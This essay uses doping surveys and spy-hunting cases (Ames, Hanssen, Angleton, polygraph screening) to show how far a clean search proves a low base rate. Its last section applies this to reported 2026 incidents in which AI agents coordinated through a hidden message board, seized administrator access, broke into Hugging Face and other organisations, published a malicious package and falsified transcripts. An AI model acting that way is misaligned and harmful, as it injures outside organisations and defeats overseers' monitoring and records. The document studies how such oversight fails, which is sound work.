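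Dividing 0.5 by 43.6 would not give the probability that a test detects doping, because the survey covers a year and many substances leave the body much sooner. An athlete who doped in the spring and stopped in time could truthfully answer yes in August and still test negative. But if the survey figures are even roughly correct, the gap between the two numbers is so wide that a low rate of positive tests is poor evidence that a sport is clean.

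#### The same athletes, a different answer

Athletes at the World Championships and the Pan-Arab Games also took a second kind of survey, whose results appeared eleven years later in *Hidden figures* (Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues, 2022). They saw five statements, four about birthdays and one about doping, and reported only how many were true. Each birthday statement had an even chance of being true, so the average count should be two if nobody had doped and higher if some had. Petróczi and colleagues estimated that 21.2% of athletes at the World Championships and 10.6% at the Pan-Arab Games had doped. The intervals are wide, and the one for the Pan-Arab Games starts at 1.8%, below the rate of positive tests.

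These estimates needed large corrections. Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues (2023) point out in *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes* that the average count at both events was below two, which taken literally means that a negative share of athletes had doped. Petróczi and colleagues assumed that some people, including 32% of those at the World Championships, had ignored the instructions and picked a low number to be safe. Ulrich and colleagues assumed instead that athletes had left out some true statements, either on purpose or because they lost count while adding in their heads. Fitting their model to the same answers, they estimated doping at 37% and 40% or more at the two events.

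A question about vitamins and other supplements helps to choose between the doping estimates. Other research suggests that about 70% of elite athletes take supplements. The birthday-or-doping format also gave 70% at the Pan-Arab Games, while the counting format gave 8.6% under Petróczi's assumptions and 55% under Ulrich's. These results are strong evidence against the lowest doping estimates.

Random answers could have inflated the high estimates. If everyone answered yes or no at random, the first survey would report 50% doping, which is close to what it found. But random answers pull the estimate towards 50% and never past it, so they can't fully explain the 57.1% at the Pan-Arab Games. At the World Championships, if only 20% of athletes had doped, almost four in five would have had to answer at random to produce 43.6%. Ulrich and colleagues tested various kinds of careless and dishonest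 answering and concluded that at least 30% of athletes at the World Championships and 45% at the Pan-Arab Games had doped.

Even so, the estimate depends heavily on the choice of survey. Petróczi and colleagues cite another study in which the same people answered in both formats, giving estimates of 55.4% and 12.8%. Sagoe, Cruyff and colleagues (2026), in *Doping Prevalence in Sport from Indirect Estimation Models*, combined 34 studies and estimated that 14.1% of competitive athletes in mixed-sport samples had doped in the past year, whereas about 1% of doping tests come back positive. Where researchers had measured compliance, an average of 29% of respondents had not followed the survey instructions.

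#### Why it would not work for spies

An intelligence service could survey its staff the same way if they believed the survey protected them. Someone trained to deceive the service might well answer no regardless. Suppose, though, that every spy told the truth and one person in 2,000 (0.05%) was a spy. The birthday answers would still add so much noise that the survey would need about 4.8 million respondents to measure this rate to within 0.05 percentage points. That is more than the number of Americans eligible for a security clearance in 2015. If one respondent in 100 answered at random, the estimate would rise by half a percentage point, ten times the true rate.

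No service appears to have published such a survey about espionage, and given these numbers, it would have little reason to try. The method is more useful for lesser offences. For example, the CIA could have used the birthday method to ask the 1,790 employees in its survey after Aldrich Ames's arrest whether they had ever taken classified papers home. If 10% had done so and everyone answered honestly, the survey would have measured that share to within about three percentage points.

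## What does it mean when a search finds nothing?

Suppose an intelligence service chose 10,000 of its cleared staff at random, investigated each of them and found no spies. Whether the director can tell the government that the service has few spies or none depends on how likely her investigators were to recognise a spy when they investigated one.

### How much a clean search proves

If nobody in the service is a spy, the investigators will find nothing (leaving aside false accusations). If one person in 2,000 is a spy, the 10,000 people should include about five spies, and the chance of finding nothing depends on recall, the share of real cases that a check flags. Investigators would find nothing only about 2% of the time with a recall of 80%, but 78% of the time with a recall of 5%.

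The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favours one possibility over another:

**likelihood ratio = chance of finding nothing if there are no spies ÷ chance of finding nothing if one person in 2,000 is a spy**

The likelihood ratio is about 55 at 80% recall and 1.3 at 5% recall. If the director had thought the two possibilities equally likely, she should now put the chance that one in 2,000 is a spy at about 2% after the search with 80% recall and 44% after the one with 5%. She has learned almost nothing from the second search, though it took just as much work.

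She can also ask how high the base rate could be. If the base rate is *p* and the recall is *s*, each check finds a spy with probability *p × s*. The chance that *n* independent checks all find nothing is (1 − *p × s*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n × p × s* is about 3. So:

**95% upper bound on the base rate ≈ 3 ÷ (n × s)**

With perfect recall this is the "rule of three" that statisticians use when they have seen no cases of something. If the true rate were above the bound, a search of this size would come up empty less than 5% of the time. For 10,000 checks that find nothing, the bounds are:

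| Recall | Upper bound on the base rate | Spies in a workforce of a million |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.0375% | up to 375 |
| 40% | 0.075% | up to 750 |
| 5% | 0.6% | up to 6,000 |
| 0.1% | 30% | up to 300,000 |

A director who doesn't know the recall doesn't know which row applies to her. More checks lower the bound in every row, but she still won't know which row is hers. The checks also have to be independent. Interviewing the same 1,000 people ten times doesn't count as 10,000 independent checks, because a spy who has fooled the interviewer once will probably do it again.

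### When the recall is unknown, or the offender knows the check

People who sell or run security equipment often think they know its recall. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) describes a company that made portal monitors, the gates that detect nuclear material on people leaving a site. The company gave a security expert a radioactive sample that it was confident the monitor would detect. He carried it through undetected three times out of five. The best estimate of the monitor's recall is 40%, but with only five trials, anything from about 5% to 85% would fit the result.

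Even a long series of tests can mislead if the guards know what to expect. At Y-12, a nuclear weapons complex in Tennessee, the contractor Wackenhut earned "outstanding" scores and $2.2 million in bonuses for repelling mock attacks. In 2004 an inspector general found that managers had been telling the guards, up to three weeks ahead, which buildings the attackers would target and how many attackers there would be. Several participants said that the guards had also disabled the sensors in their laser-tag gear so that hits wouldn't register.

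Offenders can prepare too. In the mid-2000s Bunn visited a Russian institute where staff leaving the nuclear vault passed through two portal monitors, a sensitive American one and a less sensitive Russian one. On Thursdays a neighbouring building released enough radiation to set off the American monitor, so the staff switched it off. Suppose the two monitors together catch 80% of thefts and the Russian one alone catches 10%. An inspector testing on random weekdays would measure a recall of 66%. But every insider knew the American monitor was off on Thursdays, and a thief who chose that day would face a recall of 10%. If 10,000 checks found nothing, the inspector would calculate an upper bound of 0.045%, but the correct bound for thieves who choose Thursdays would be 0.3%.

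Intelligence officers have the same advantage. Robert Hanssen searched the FBI's database for his name to see whether anyone was investigating him. Measured recall therefore applies only to offenders who behave like those in the test, and the people a service most wants to catch are the least likely to behave that way.

### Loyalty, deterrence or blindness

*Counterintelligence in the Turbulent 1960s and 1970s*, a history of American spy-catching, reports only one espionage arrest between 1966 and 1975. Americans may have been unusually loyal in those years. Some may have been tempted but afraid of getting caught. Or some may have spied without the authorities noticing.

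John Walker, Robert Lipka and Manuel Rocha were later found to have been working for foreign services during those ten years, so the first two possibilities cannot be the complete explanation. The FBI and the CIA had to cooperate to catch such people, but they had almost no relations from 1966 to 1972. Officials also preferred to deal with spies quietly, so a lack of arrests does not prove that no spies were caught.

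Someone judging a quiet period at the time can't wait for later arrests, but the three explanations lead to different expectations about other evidence:

| Explanation for few catches | Losses nobody can explain | Independent audit with better recall | If scrutiny rises | If scrutiny falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Few | Finds few betrayers | Catches stay low | Betrayals stay low |
| Deterrence | Few | Finds few betrayers | Catches stay low | Betrayals increase |
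| Blindness | Continue | Finds many | Catches increase | Little changes |

Losses and audits can help to distinguish blindness from loyalty and deterrence. Increased scrutiny can too, as it did for Arthur Andersen's former clients, if it reaches what the old checks missed. Loyalty and deterrence look alike until the checks weaken. For a minor offence, an employer could separate them by announcing an end to bag searches at one site while continuing to count missing documents there. If losses rose, the searches had been deterring people. This test would be too risky with nuclear secrets.

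A check can deter people whom it would not have caught. Aldrich Ames later said that he might not have decided to spy in April 1985 had he known that the CIA would give him a polygraph (lie detector) test the following year. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's report on his case, he was "very anxious and tremendously worried" before the test, but he passed. Ames had reasons to shift some blame onto the CIA, but his story is plausible, because deterrence depends on what people believe about a check, not on how many spies it would catch. For the same reason, a service can't conclude that a check is good at catching spies just because staff behave well while it is in force.

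The reverse happened at the CIA, where guards had stopped examining packages leaving headquarters. Ames knew this, and on 13 June 1985 he carried out five to seven pounds of secret messages in plastic bags. Searches might have caught him or deterred him from trying.

### Would the damage show?

A security chief might reply that she doesn't need to know what share of traitors her checks catch, because serious betrayal has consequences. Agents disappear, operations fail and an enemy seems to know the service's plans. If many insiders were betraying the service, it would be suffering losses it couldn't explain. It isn't, so she would conclude that there can't be many.

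Inferring that there is no insider because no damage has been traced to one is like inferring it from a search that found nothing. The recall here is the chance that someone notices the damage multiplied by the chance that someone then traces it to a betrayal. If a service notices 90% of serious losses but traces only a fifth of those to an insider, the recall is 18%.

Ames caused unusually noticeable losses. He gave the KGB the names of more than ten important sources in a single delivery. Over the following months, the CIA learned that the Soviets were arresting its agents one after another. It counted more than 20 compromised operations. The Senate committee's report describes how officials explained the losses at the time.

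Investigators first suspected Edward Lee Howard, a former CIA employee who sold secrets to the KGB after the agency dismissed him. He was guilty, but he could account for fewer than half of the losses, and by the end of 1985 the division that ran Soviet operations understood that there had to be another cause. The CIA then considered whether the KGB was intercepting its communications and ran tests to provoke a reaction. The KGB did not react, which could have meant that it wasn't listening or that it had recognised the bait.

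Next, a senior official reviewed the compromised cases and concluded that each had failed because of its own problems. That is a poor explanation for so many failures together, even if it may have sounded reasonable for each case. If the CIA had 50 such operations, each with a 5% chance of failing in any year through its own flaws, it would expect two or three failures a year, and ten or more in only about one year out of 6,300. Yet, according to the CIA's inspector general, the agency never totally rejected the theory that each case had failed because of its own problems.

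The division had meanwhile restricted access to its new Soviet cases, and these seemed to survive. Some officials later concluded that the problem, whatever it was, had gone away. But their survival showed at most that the betrayer couldn't reach the new cases or that the KGB had chosen to leave them alone. Ames was still delivering documents, first in Washington and then in Rome. By the time the FBI arrested him in 1994, his betrayals had led to the deaths of at least ten sources and compromised more than 100 operations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Underlining a Monumental CIA Snafu*.

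Ames's arrest then hid Hanssen's spying. Hanssen had betrayed some of the same cases, as ClearanceJobs' *CIA Traitor Aldrich Ames Pleaded Guilty to Espionage for Russia* (2021) points out, but investigators had attributed those losses to Howard and Ames. Once they had a confessed traitor who had known about a case, its loss gave them no reason to look for anyone else, even if a second person had also betrayed it.

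The security chief's argument has some force. The losses of 1985 convinced the people closest to them within months that something was badly wrong, so a service with no such losses has some reason to think it doesn't have an Ames. But the KGB's behaviour was unusual, and a more patient service would have left fewer signs. The CIA's own spy-catchers expected an enemy with a source inside the agency to protect him by not arresting everyone he named at once. Ames's handlers told him they regretted the arrests and believed their political leaders had felt they had little choice.

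Many betrayals also do no damage that anyone would notice. A copied document is still in its file. Even physical theft can pass unnoticed. Bunn and Sagan write that in the nuclear thefts whose circumstances are unknown, someone took bulk material without anyone realising it was missing. Even when damage is obvious, investigators may not find the culprit. Camp and Williams report in *Preliminary Results from a Comparative Analysis of Counterintelligence and Insider Threat Mitigation* that investigators never identified who sabotaged the Doel 4 reactor in Belgium in 2014.

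The Ames case can't show how often officials blame betrayal on something else. Historians can list only the wrong explanations that somebody later corrected.

### Trusting too much

Bunn and Sagan describe a common mistake they call NIMO ("not in my organization"), in which managers come to believe that insider threats are a problem only for other organizations. This happens at intelligence agencies and nuclear sites because they think of their staff as a carefully screened elite and have reasons to keep praising their loyalty. Casinos and diamond mines, by contrast, assume that some employees steal.

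In 1984 the Indian prime minister, Indira Gandhi, received death threats after she sent troops against Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple at Amritsar. Her security staff prepared for an attack from outside. When officials suggested moving Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter, she refused because she felt she could not claim to be secular and remove them from her house. That October she was killed by two of them, including a long-serving guard who was her personal favourite. She was right that almost all Sikh guards were loyal, and removing them would have been unjust to those men. But this guard's years of good service were weak evidence about what he would do after Amritsar.

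In Stanford News' *Insider threats often go undetected in high-security organizations, Stanford scholar finds*, Sagan points out that betrayals that are improbable on any given day become probable over time. If the chance of a serious betrayal is one in 5,000 each day, 93% of years will pass without one, but there is an 89% chance of at least one in 30 years. Five years without a betrayal are roughly what a manager should expect whether or not that risk exists.

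Confidence can also lower recall. At Y-12 in 2012, an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four layers of fences and hammered on the wall of a building that held enough uranium for thousands of bombs. They had set off several alarms, but a new detection system was producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, the cameras for checking them had been broken for months, and the guards had apparently grown tired of looking. Guards inside the building heard the hammering and assumed it was construction work, though it was before dawn.

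The same thing happens with warnings about people. In 1986, Ames's polygraph showed a reaction when the examiner asked whether a foreign service had ever tried to recruit him. Ames said he was worried about an approach in Rome. The examiner accepted this and described him as "bright [and] direct", and the official result was that the test had found nothing. When the FBI looked at the charts in 1993, it thought this reaction had never been resolved and saw significant signs of deception on another question, about disclosing secrets. (The FBI already suspected him by then, which may have made the signs easier to see.) People who expect no betrayal explain away the signs, and the resulting lack of cases seems to confirm their expectation.

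Bunn and Sagan set out to collect failures, so a manager can't use their examples to estimate how often her trust is misplaced. They think serious insider threats may well be rare in nuclear security, and they advise testing the protections as realistically as possible rather than assuming the staff are guilty.

### Suspecting too much

James Angleton made the opposite mistake. In December 1961 a KGB officer named Anatoliy Golitsyn defected and told the CIA about one Soviet agent, known as Sasha, who had worked for the agency in Germany. Royden (2011) reports in *James J. Angleton, Anatoliy Golitsyn, and the "Monster Plot"*, a once secret article in the CIA's journal, that Golitsyn at first knew of no other spies in the agency. By October 1964, after Angleton had let him read CIA files, Golitsyn was naming five people and saying there could be 30.

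Under Angleton's reasoning, a search that found nothing could not show that there were no spies. He believed that the KGB was deceiving the West on a vast scale and that the deception would work only if spies inside the CIA reported on its success. He therefore considered the spies "certain to exist" and saw the task as identifying them. When another KGB defector, Yuriy Nosenko, contradicted Golitsyn, Angleton took him for a fake sent to protect the spies. By the same logic, any Soviet source who vouched for Nosenko had to be fake too.

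Angleton thought a search was just as likely to find no spies if the CIA was full of them as if it had none. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so an empty search isn't evidence either way. That can be a reasonable view of a check with very low recall. But it means the search also gave Angleton no evidence that there were spies, and he went on treating particular people as suspects.

Golitsyn thought that Sasha's surname began with K and ended in "ski". Peter Karlow, a CIA officer who had served in Germany, was born Klibanski. The FBI investigated him and concluded in 1963 that he was not Sasha, but the CIA forced him to resign anyway. The real Sasha was Igor Orlov, a contract agent who had stopped working for the CIA in 1961. The agency took more than 25 years to apologise to Karlow and pay him a reported sum of nearly $500,000, according to The Intercept's *How the CIA Writes History* (2016).

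Angleton once sent Richard Kovich orchids and a note congratulating him on his work with a Soviet source, according to The New York Sun's *Richard Kovich, 79, CIA Mole Suspect Who Cleared Name*. Kovich later became a suspect, and his career stalled even though the FBI found no basis for an investigation. David Murphy, who ran the Soviet division and had supported Angleton's theory, also became a suspect. Angleton's own staff cleared Murphy in 1970, but Angleton still distrusted him.

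Estimates of the total harm vary. Royden writes that "scores" of officers reportedly had their files reviewed. Deseret News' *20-Year Search for CIA Moles Was Shattering* describes a book by the journalist David Wise, who counted more than 120 damaged or destroyed careers. The CIA also held Nosenko in isolation and interrogated him for more than three years before accepting that he was genuine.

The search harmed the CIA's intelligence work as well as people. Angleton dismissed Dimitriy Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer, as a KGB plant, though Polyakov became one of the CIA's most productive Soviet sources. An internal CIA study of Angleton's theory, which colleagues came to call the "Monster Plot", found that it had made it harder to develop new sources and had cast doubt on existing ones. The study did not measure how many opportunities the agency had lost, because searching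 the case files would have taken too long. Excessive suspicion also has a missing denominator, the unknown number of Soviet officials who would have helped the CIA if it had believed them.

Angleton had reason to suspect that the KGB had penetrated the CIA. It had placed Kim Philby and others in the British services, and Robarge (2009), in *Cunning Passages, Contrived Corridors*, a CIA historian's assessment, considers the suspicion justified. Robarge also notes that no Soviet penetration of the agency besides Sasha is known from Angleton's 20 years in charge. He was writing 35 years later, after many defections and the opening of several archives, so the lack of other known cases is stronger evidence that there were none than it would have been in 1974. It is not evidence about other countries' spies, because Angleton largely ignored the East German, Czech, Chinese and Cuban services.

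A milder version of Angleton's premise is still common. The New Republic calls it an "actuarial certainty" that spies are at work inside the US government and concludes that counterintelligence officers who aren't finding them have failed. The first claim is reasonable for a government with millions of cleared staff, but the head of a particular office can't use it to determine whether she has a spy. If she accepts that an empty search always means failure, she will be under pressure to find one.

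### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) shows how hard it is to avoid both mistakes with an imperfect test. The council, which advises the US government on science, imagined 10,000 employees of whom ten are spies. It assumed a polygraph more accurate than the research gives any reason to expect. The examiners must still decide how strong a reaction counts as a failure, and the council worked out the results for two thresholds:

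| | Sensitive threshold | Cautious threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Chance that someone who fails is a spy | 1 in 201 | 1 in 21 |
| Chance that someone who passes is a spy | 1 in 4,197 | 1 in 1,245 |

With the sensitive threshold, the examiners catch most of the spies but also place nearly 1,600 loyal people under suspicion. Treating all of them as Angleton treated Karlow would wreck the organisation. The cautious threshold clears almost everyone and gives the right answer for 99.5% of employees, but a test that passed everybody would be right for 99.9%.

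At the cautious threshold, passing the test lowers the chance that an employee is a spy only from one in 1,000 to one in 1,245. An agency that relaxed its other checks because nearly all its staff had passed would be making a serious mistake, and the council warns against this false sense of security. It adds that a programme that fails very few people might still deter spies and prompt confessions, but that nobody should rely on it to detect spies.

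Doctors also screen for rare diseases with imperfect tests, but they usually have a more accurate test for people who test positive on the first. The council found no such follow-up for the polygraph and concluded that agencies, if they use it at all, should treat a failure only as a reason to investigate further. Agencies would then have to investigate 1,606 people to find eight spies, and the other two spies would have passed the test.

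The US Energy Department, whose programme had prompted much of this concern, later cut its polygraph screening from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. At the council's sensitive threshold, the change would reduce the number of loyal employees under suspicion from about 3,200 to 400 or fewer. The department would also no longer test any spies among the at least 17,500 employees dropped from screening.

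## How late has misbehaviour by AI agents been discovered?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools such as a command line or a web browser. Given a task, it chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again, sometimes for days. One attempt at a task is called a run. The surrounding software normally saves a transcript of each run, a kind of record that no security service has for its staff. The transcript contains the commands, the results and often the reasoning the model wrote along the way (its chain of thought).

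In 2026, three organisations learned that agents they were testing had acted against outsiders without permission. The discoveries came between a few days and about seven months after the actions. This lag would be close to zero if transcripts were complete and somebody read each one straight away.

### The message board at OpenAI

In May 2026 OpenAI was training new research models. It meant to keep most of the agents apart and blocked many of them from the internet. They could still install software from an internal store called Artifactory and read files that other agents had left there. OpenAI's technical report dates the first message to 12 May, when an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note asking others to upload it. Other agents began finding notes like this the next day, and over time they turned the store into a message board.

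Staff came across the board more than once. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using it and other activity in which agents reached the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the scanning to a cybersecurity test and saw that its agents were using the store as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue.

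Late on 4 July, the agents used the store so heavily that it crashed. Investigators found the next day that agents had gained administrator control, and responded by taking the store offline and rebuilding it, which cleared the board. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders of this response did not know about the board or its significance. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had set up a new board in the rebuilt store.

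The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which each had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and that about 1,200 of them used the main new board between 8 and 13 July. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find out how the test was scored.

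The agents began running commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI got in touch, but only as a customer checking whether the intruder had affected its own data.

Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged unusual use of credentials inside OpenAI's network, where agents were taking over research computers. OpenAI says this activity played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. But while investigating it, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face on 20 July and learned that it had already replaced two of the credentials because of its own break-in.

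OpenAI linked its agents to the attack nine days after they first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, because of an alert about something else. Without that alert, Hugging Face might still have traced the attack, because its own investigation had turned up the address of OpenAI's store.

### Did the messages go unnoticed for months?

Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenAI models behind 'unprecedented cybersecurity incident' teamed up to break out* said that agents had left each other messages for months, "communicating undetected". The article relied on Bloomberg's report of a talk by two OpenAI employees. METR dates the first message on the main board to 8 July, only 11 days before the decisive alert.

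The two accounts describe different boards. OpenAI asked METR to investigate the period from 26 June to 13 July, so the earlier notes were outside its scope, and nearly all the transcripts METR read came from after the rebuild. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026), reporting on the same talk, also places the first notes in May. Agents had been leaving notes for 68 days, from 12 May to 19 July, so "months" is fair, although no single board is known to have lasted that long.

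One team saw the activity about two weeks after the first note and responders saw it again after 46 days, so it is wrong to call it "undetected". As in the case of Ana Montes, whose colleague reported his suspicions five years before her arrest, someone inside the organisation had the relevant information, but it did not lead to effective action. A researcher could put the discovery lag at 14, 46 or 68 days, depending on whether discovery means that someone saw the behaviour, incident responders saw it, or an alert led OpenAI to shut the agents down.

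The starting date is also debatable. OpenAI's report describes an agent using a stranger's exposed Hugging Face credential on 13 May to search for a file, and others using six such credentials on 26 May. OpenAI found no evidence connecting the second episode with the July attack, but counting unauthorised use of outside accounts would move the starting date about eight weeks earlier.

### What Anthropic found when it looked

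Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began checking its own tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced its agents' role in the attack. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs. By 24 July, staff had identified three incidents in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the test machines were connected to the internet by mistake.

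In one incident, Claude published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. PyPI's automatic security checks removed the package after about an hour, but Anthropic did not learn that Claude had published it until the July review. Of the three organisations whose systems Claude entered, Anthropic could initially reach two, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

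The earliest of Anthropic's three incidents dated from April. In a letter to the company, members of Congress called it troubling that the incident had gone undetected for roughly three months and that the review began only after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic found all three incidents within about a day of starting to look. Nearly all of the three-month delay therefore came before the search began, so it is weak evidence of how hard the incidents were to find.

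The July review also missed a fourth incident, which Anthropic disclosed in September. An early version of its Claude Opus 4.6 model had caused it in January 2026. The review had left out a set of transcripts from runs that turned out to have had internet access too. Staff came across the set in August while assembling material for METR. In a few weeks, the longest known lag between an incident and its discovery had risen from about three months to about seven.

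Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious.

How reassuring that is depends on what share of such incidents the search catches. Finding the four known incidents again is a weak test, since a search that caught only half would still find all four one time in 16. Staff also knew what those four looked like when they designed the search.

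Anthropic also changed its mind about what the transcripts showed. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, largely because Claude's written reasoning kept referring to a simulation. Researchers later re-ran parts of the transcripts with altered evidence and found that making the situation look more real hardly changed the behaviour of one model, Claude Mythos 5, until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness, and classes both as misalignment. A count of misalignment cases would therefore have left out these three incidents in July and included them in September.

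In an earlier Anthropic case, described in Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026), testers told Claude Mythos Preview to try to escape from a restricted environment. It succeeded, and the researcher in charge found out through an unexpected email from the model, which also published details of its actions online. The escape was not a betrayal, since the testers had asked for it, but an agent trying to stay hidden would not have sent that email.

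### Lags of days and months

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had the shortest delay before discovery, at about three days. AISI's *Incident Report* says that agents began taking unauthorised action against real people and organisations on 25 July 2026. The institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving a test system on 28 July, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. In the most serious case, an agent created fake identities to press a volunteer programmer to accept malicious code, but the programmer refused. General security monitoring caught the agents' activity because AISI was not monitoring the test itself as it ran.

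These are the lags that the published dates allow:

| Event in 2026 | First known act | Discovery | Lag | What led to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents leave each other notes | 12 May | About 26 May | About 2 weeks | A team saw an agent using the board |
| OpenAI agents take control of the software store | 26 June | 5 July | 9 days | The store crashed |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July, by OpenAI | 9 days | An alert about other activity |
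| Earliest of Anthropic's first three incidents | April | 24 July | About 3 months | OpenAI's announcement prompted a search |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August | About 7 months | Staff were collecting transcripts for METR |
| AISI's agents act against outsiders | 25 July | 28 July | 3 days | A general security alert |

Several of these discoveries depended on luck, as many discoveries of human spies did. The FBI identified Robert Lipka after a KGB archivist defected, and Anthropic searched its transcripts after another company announced a failure. The fourth Anthropic incident, like Melita Norwood's connection with the civil servant HUNT, was found only when someone checked more records. AISI is now auditing its past tests for similar behaviour, which may add a longer lag to the table.

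Comparing seven months with the 50 years that Manuel Rocha went undetected makes the AI companies look too good at detecting misbehaviour. Anthropic began running cybersecurity tests of this kind in February 2025, so when it disclosed the January incident in September 2026, no incident in those tests could have had a lag of more than about 19 months. This is right truncation again, and it affects every case here. The lags in the table can't show whether some incidents will take ten years to find, because capable agents haven't existed for ten years.

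Agents also work much faster than spies. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, so an April run discovered in late July had been over for months. At Hugging Face, the agents went from running code in one part of the system to administrator-level access across several clusters of computers in less than 13 hours. A company that took a week to notice an agent like these would usually be too late to stop it, even though a counterintelligence service that caught every spy within a week would be extraordinarily good.

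The main advantage over human cases is that AI agents' runs are stored. An investigator can't replay what Aldrich Ames did in his office in 1985, but Anthropic could search January's runs in August and then search them again with a better method. After the attack, OpenAI used what it learned from the investigation to improve its monitoring of written reasoning, then applied the improved monitoring to earlier training runs. It found that unauthorised communication between agents had become more common during one of those runs.

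Such searches depend on accurate and complete records. METR read about 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face incident and found that agents had falsified parts of at least 96 of them, or about 7%. The falsifications it found were small experiments and easy to spot, but METR could not rule out subtler ones. Many transcripts were also missing some activity, often because the agents' computing environments had been reset. METR estimated that it had a little over 90% of what agents did on the main board.

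Most of the transcripts were so long that METR's three investigators, who spent six days at OpenAI, had to leave much of the reading to AI agents. The agents made errors that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR could not rule out that they had misled the investigators.

### The incidents in METR's Frontier Risk Report

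These cases all became public through separate announcements. A few months earlier, METR had assessed agents across several companies in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR concluded that these agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it hard to shut down.

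METR's report documented dozens of incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR drew its evidence from its own tests of the companies' models, published documents, information that the companies supplied, and an exercise in which testers tried to defeat safeguards. An incident that METR provoked in a test was found very differently from one that an employee happened to notice at work. Together, the incidents are a collection of examples that don't come from a common population of runs.

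The companies also influenced what became public. Each could withdraw silently before approving the use of its private information, and each could remove or anonymise private details. METR flagged removals only when it thought the missing details were highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. Espionage cases pass through similar filters before they enter Herbig's database. An outsider can't tell how many AI incidents the companies and METR removed, or whether a fifth company took part and left.

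Even full cooperation would not have made the collection complete. Anthropic's January incident happened before METR's assessment began on 16 February, but Anthropic did not find it until August and so couldn't have reported it. METR has since urged companies to log incidents systematically, which would at least set consistent rules for which incidents count towards the numerator.

### Runs, hours or opportunities?

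Anthropic found three incidents involving six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. After the wider search, the company knew of seven runs among 481 million transcripts, or about one in 69 million. The apparent rate fell by a factor of about 2,900 even though the number of known cases rose, because Anthropic had added a huge number of transcripts from other kinds of work.

BTW Media warned against turning even the first pair of numbers into a rate. The runs differed in model, set-up and opportunity, and four of the six affected runs reached the same organisation. Those four were repeats of a single test in which a fictional company shared its name with a real one, so they are closer to one repeated accident than to four independent cases.

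A count of runs works best when the runs are alike. AISI ran its challenge 122 times with internet access, and an agent took unauthorised action in 10 of those runs (8%). This happened in nine of the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5 (21%), one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%) and none of the other 44. These rates are much more informative than one in 69 million, but they apply only to that challenge. Some runs had faulty instructions that made the task seem impossible by legitimate means. Some agents also used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind, so the runs were not fully independent.

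Agent-hours are a better denominator when runs differ greatly in length. Suppose two developers each find misbehaviour in 10 of 1,000 runs, but the first developer's runs last an hour on average and the second's last 20 hours. The share of runs is the same, but the first developer has one case per 100 agent-hours and the second has one per 2,000, a rate 20 times lower. The number of known spies can likewise be divided by the number of people with clearances or by the total years they held them.

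Some hours are also riskier than others. OpenAI reports that its models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the July board. An hour spent on a solvable task seems to have carried much less risk than an hour stuck on an impossible one. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* similarly describes cybersecurity tests as unusually likely to produce this behaviour, so a rate from such tests should not be applied to an agent that answers customers' emails.

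The number of opportunities to misbehave is the most useful denominator for judging how an agent behaves when it could do harm. In the Hugging Face attack, the 700 attackers were at most 3.5% of the agents launched, if "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, but about 58% of the 1,200 that used the board. Among 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, METR found that over 90% joined in. A developer could truthfully report that only a few per cent of its agents had attacked another company, even though nearly all of those with the clearest opportunity had done so.

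The 533 agents read the same messages and passed each other assignments, so their decisions were not independent. If the attack had never started, the count might have been zero. Estimating how often such an attack begins would require studying many separate groups of agents, and METR studied one.

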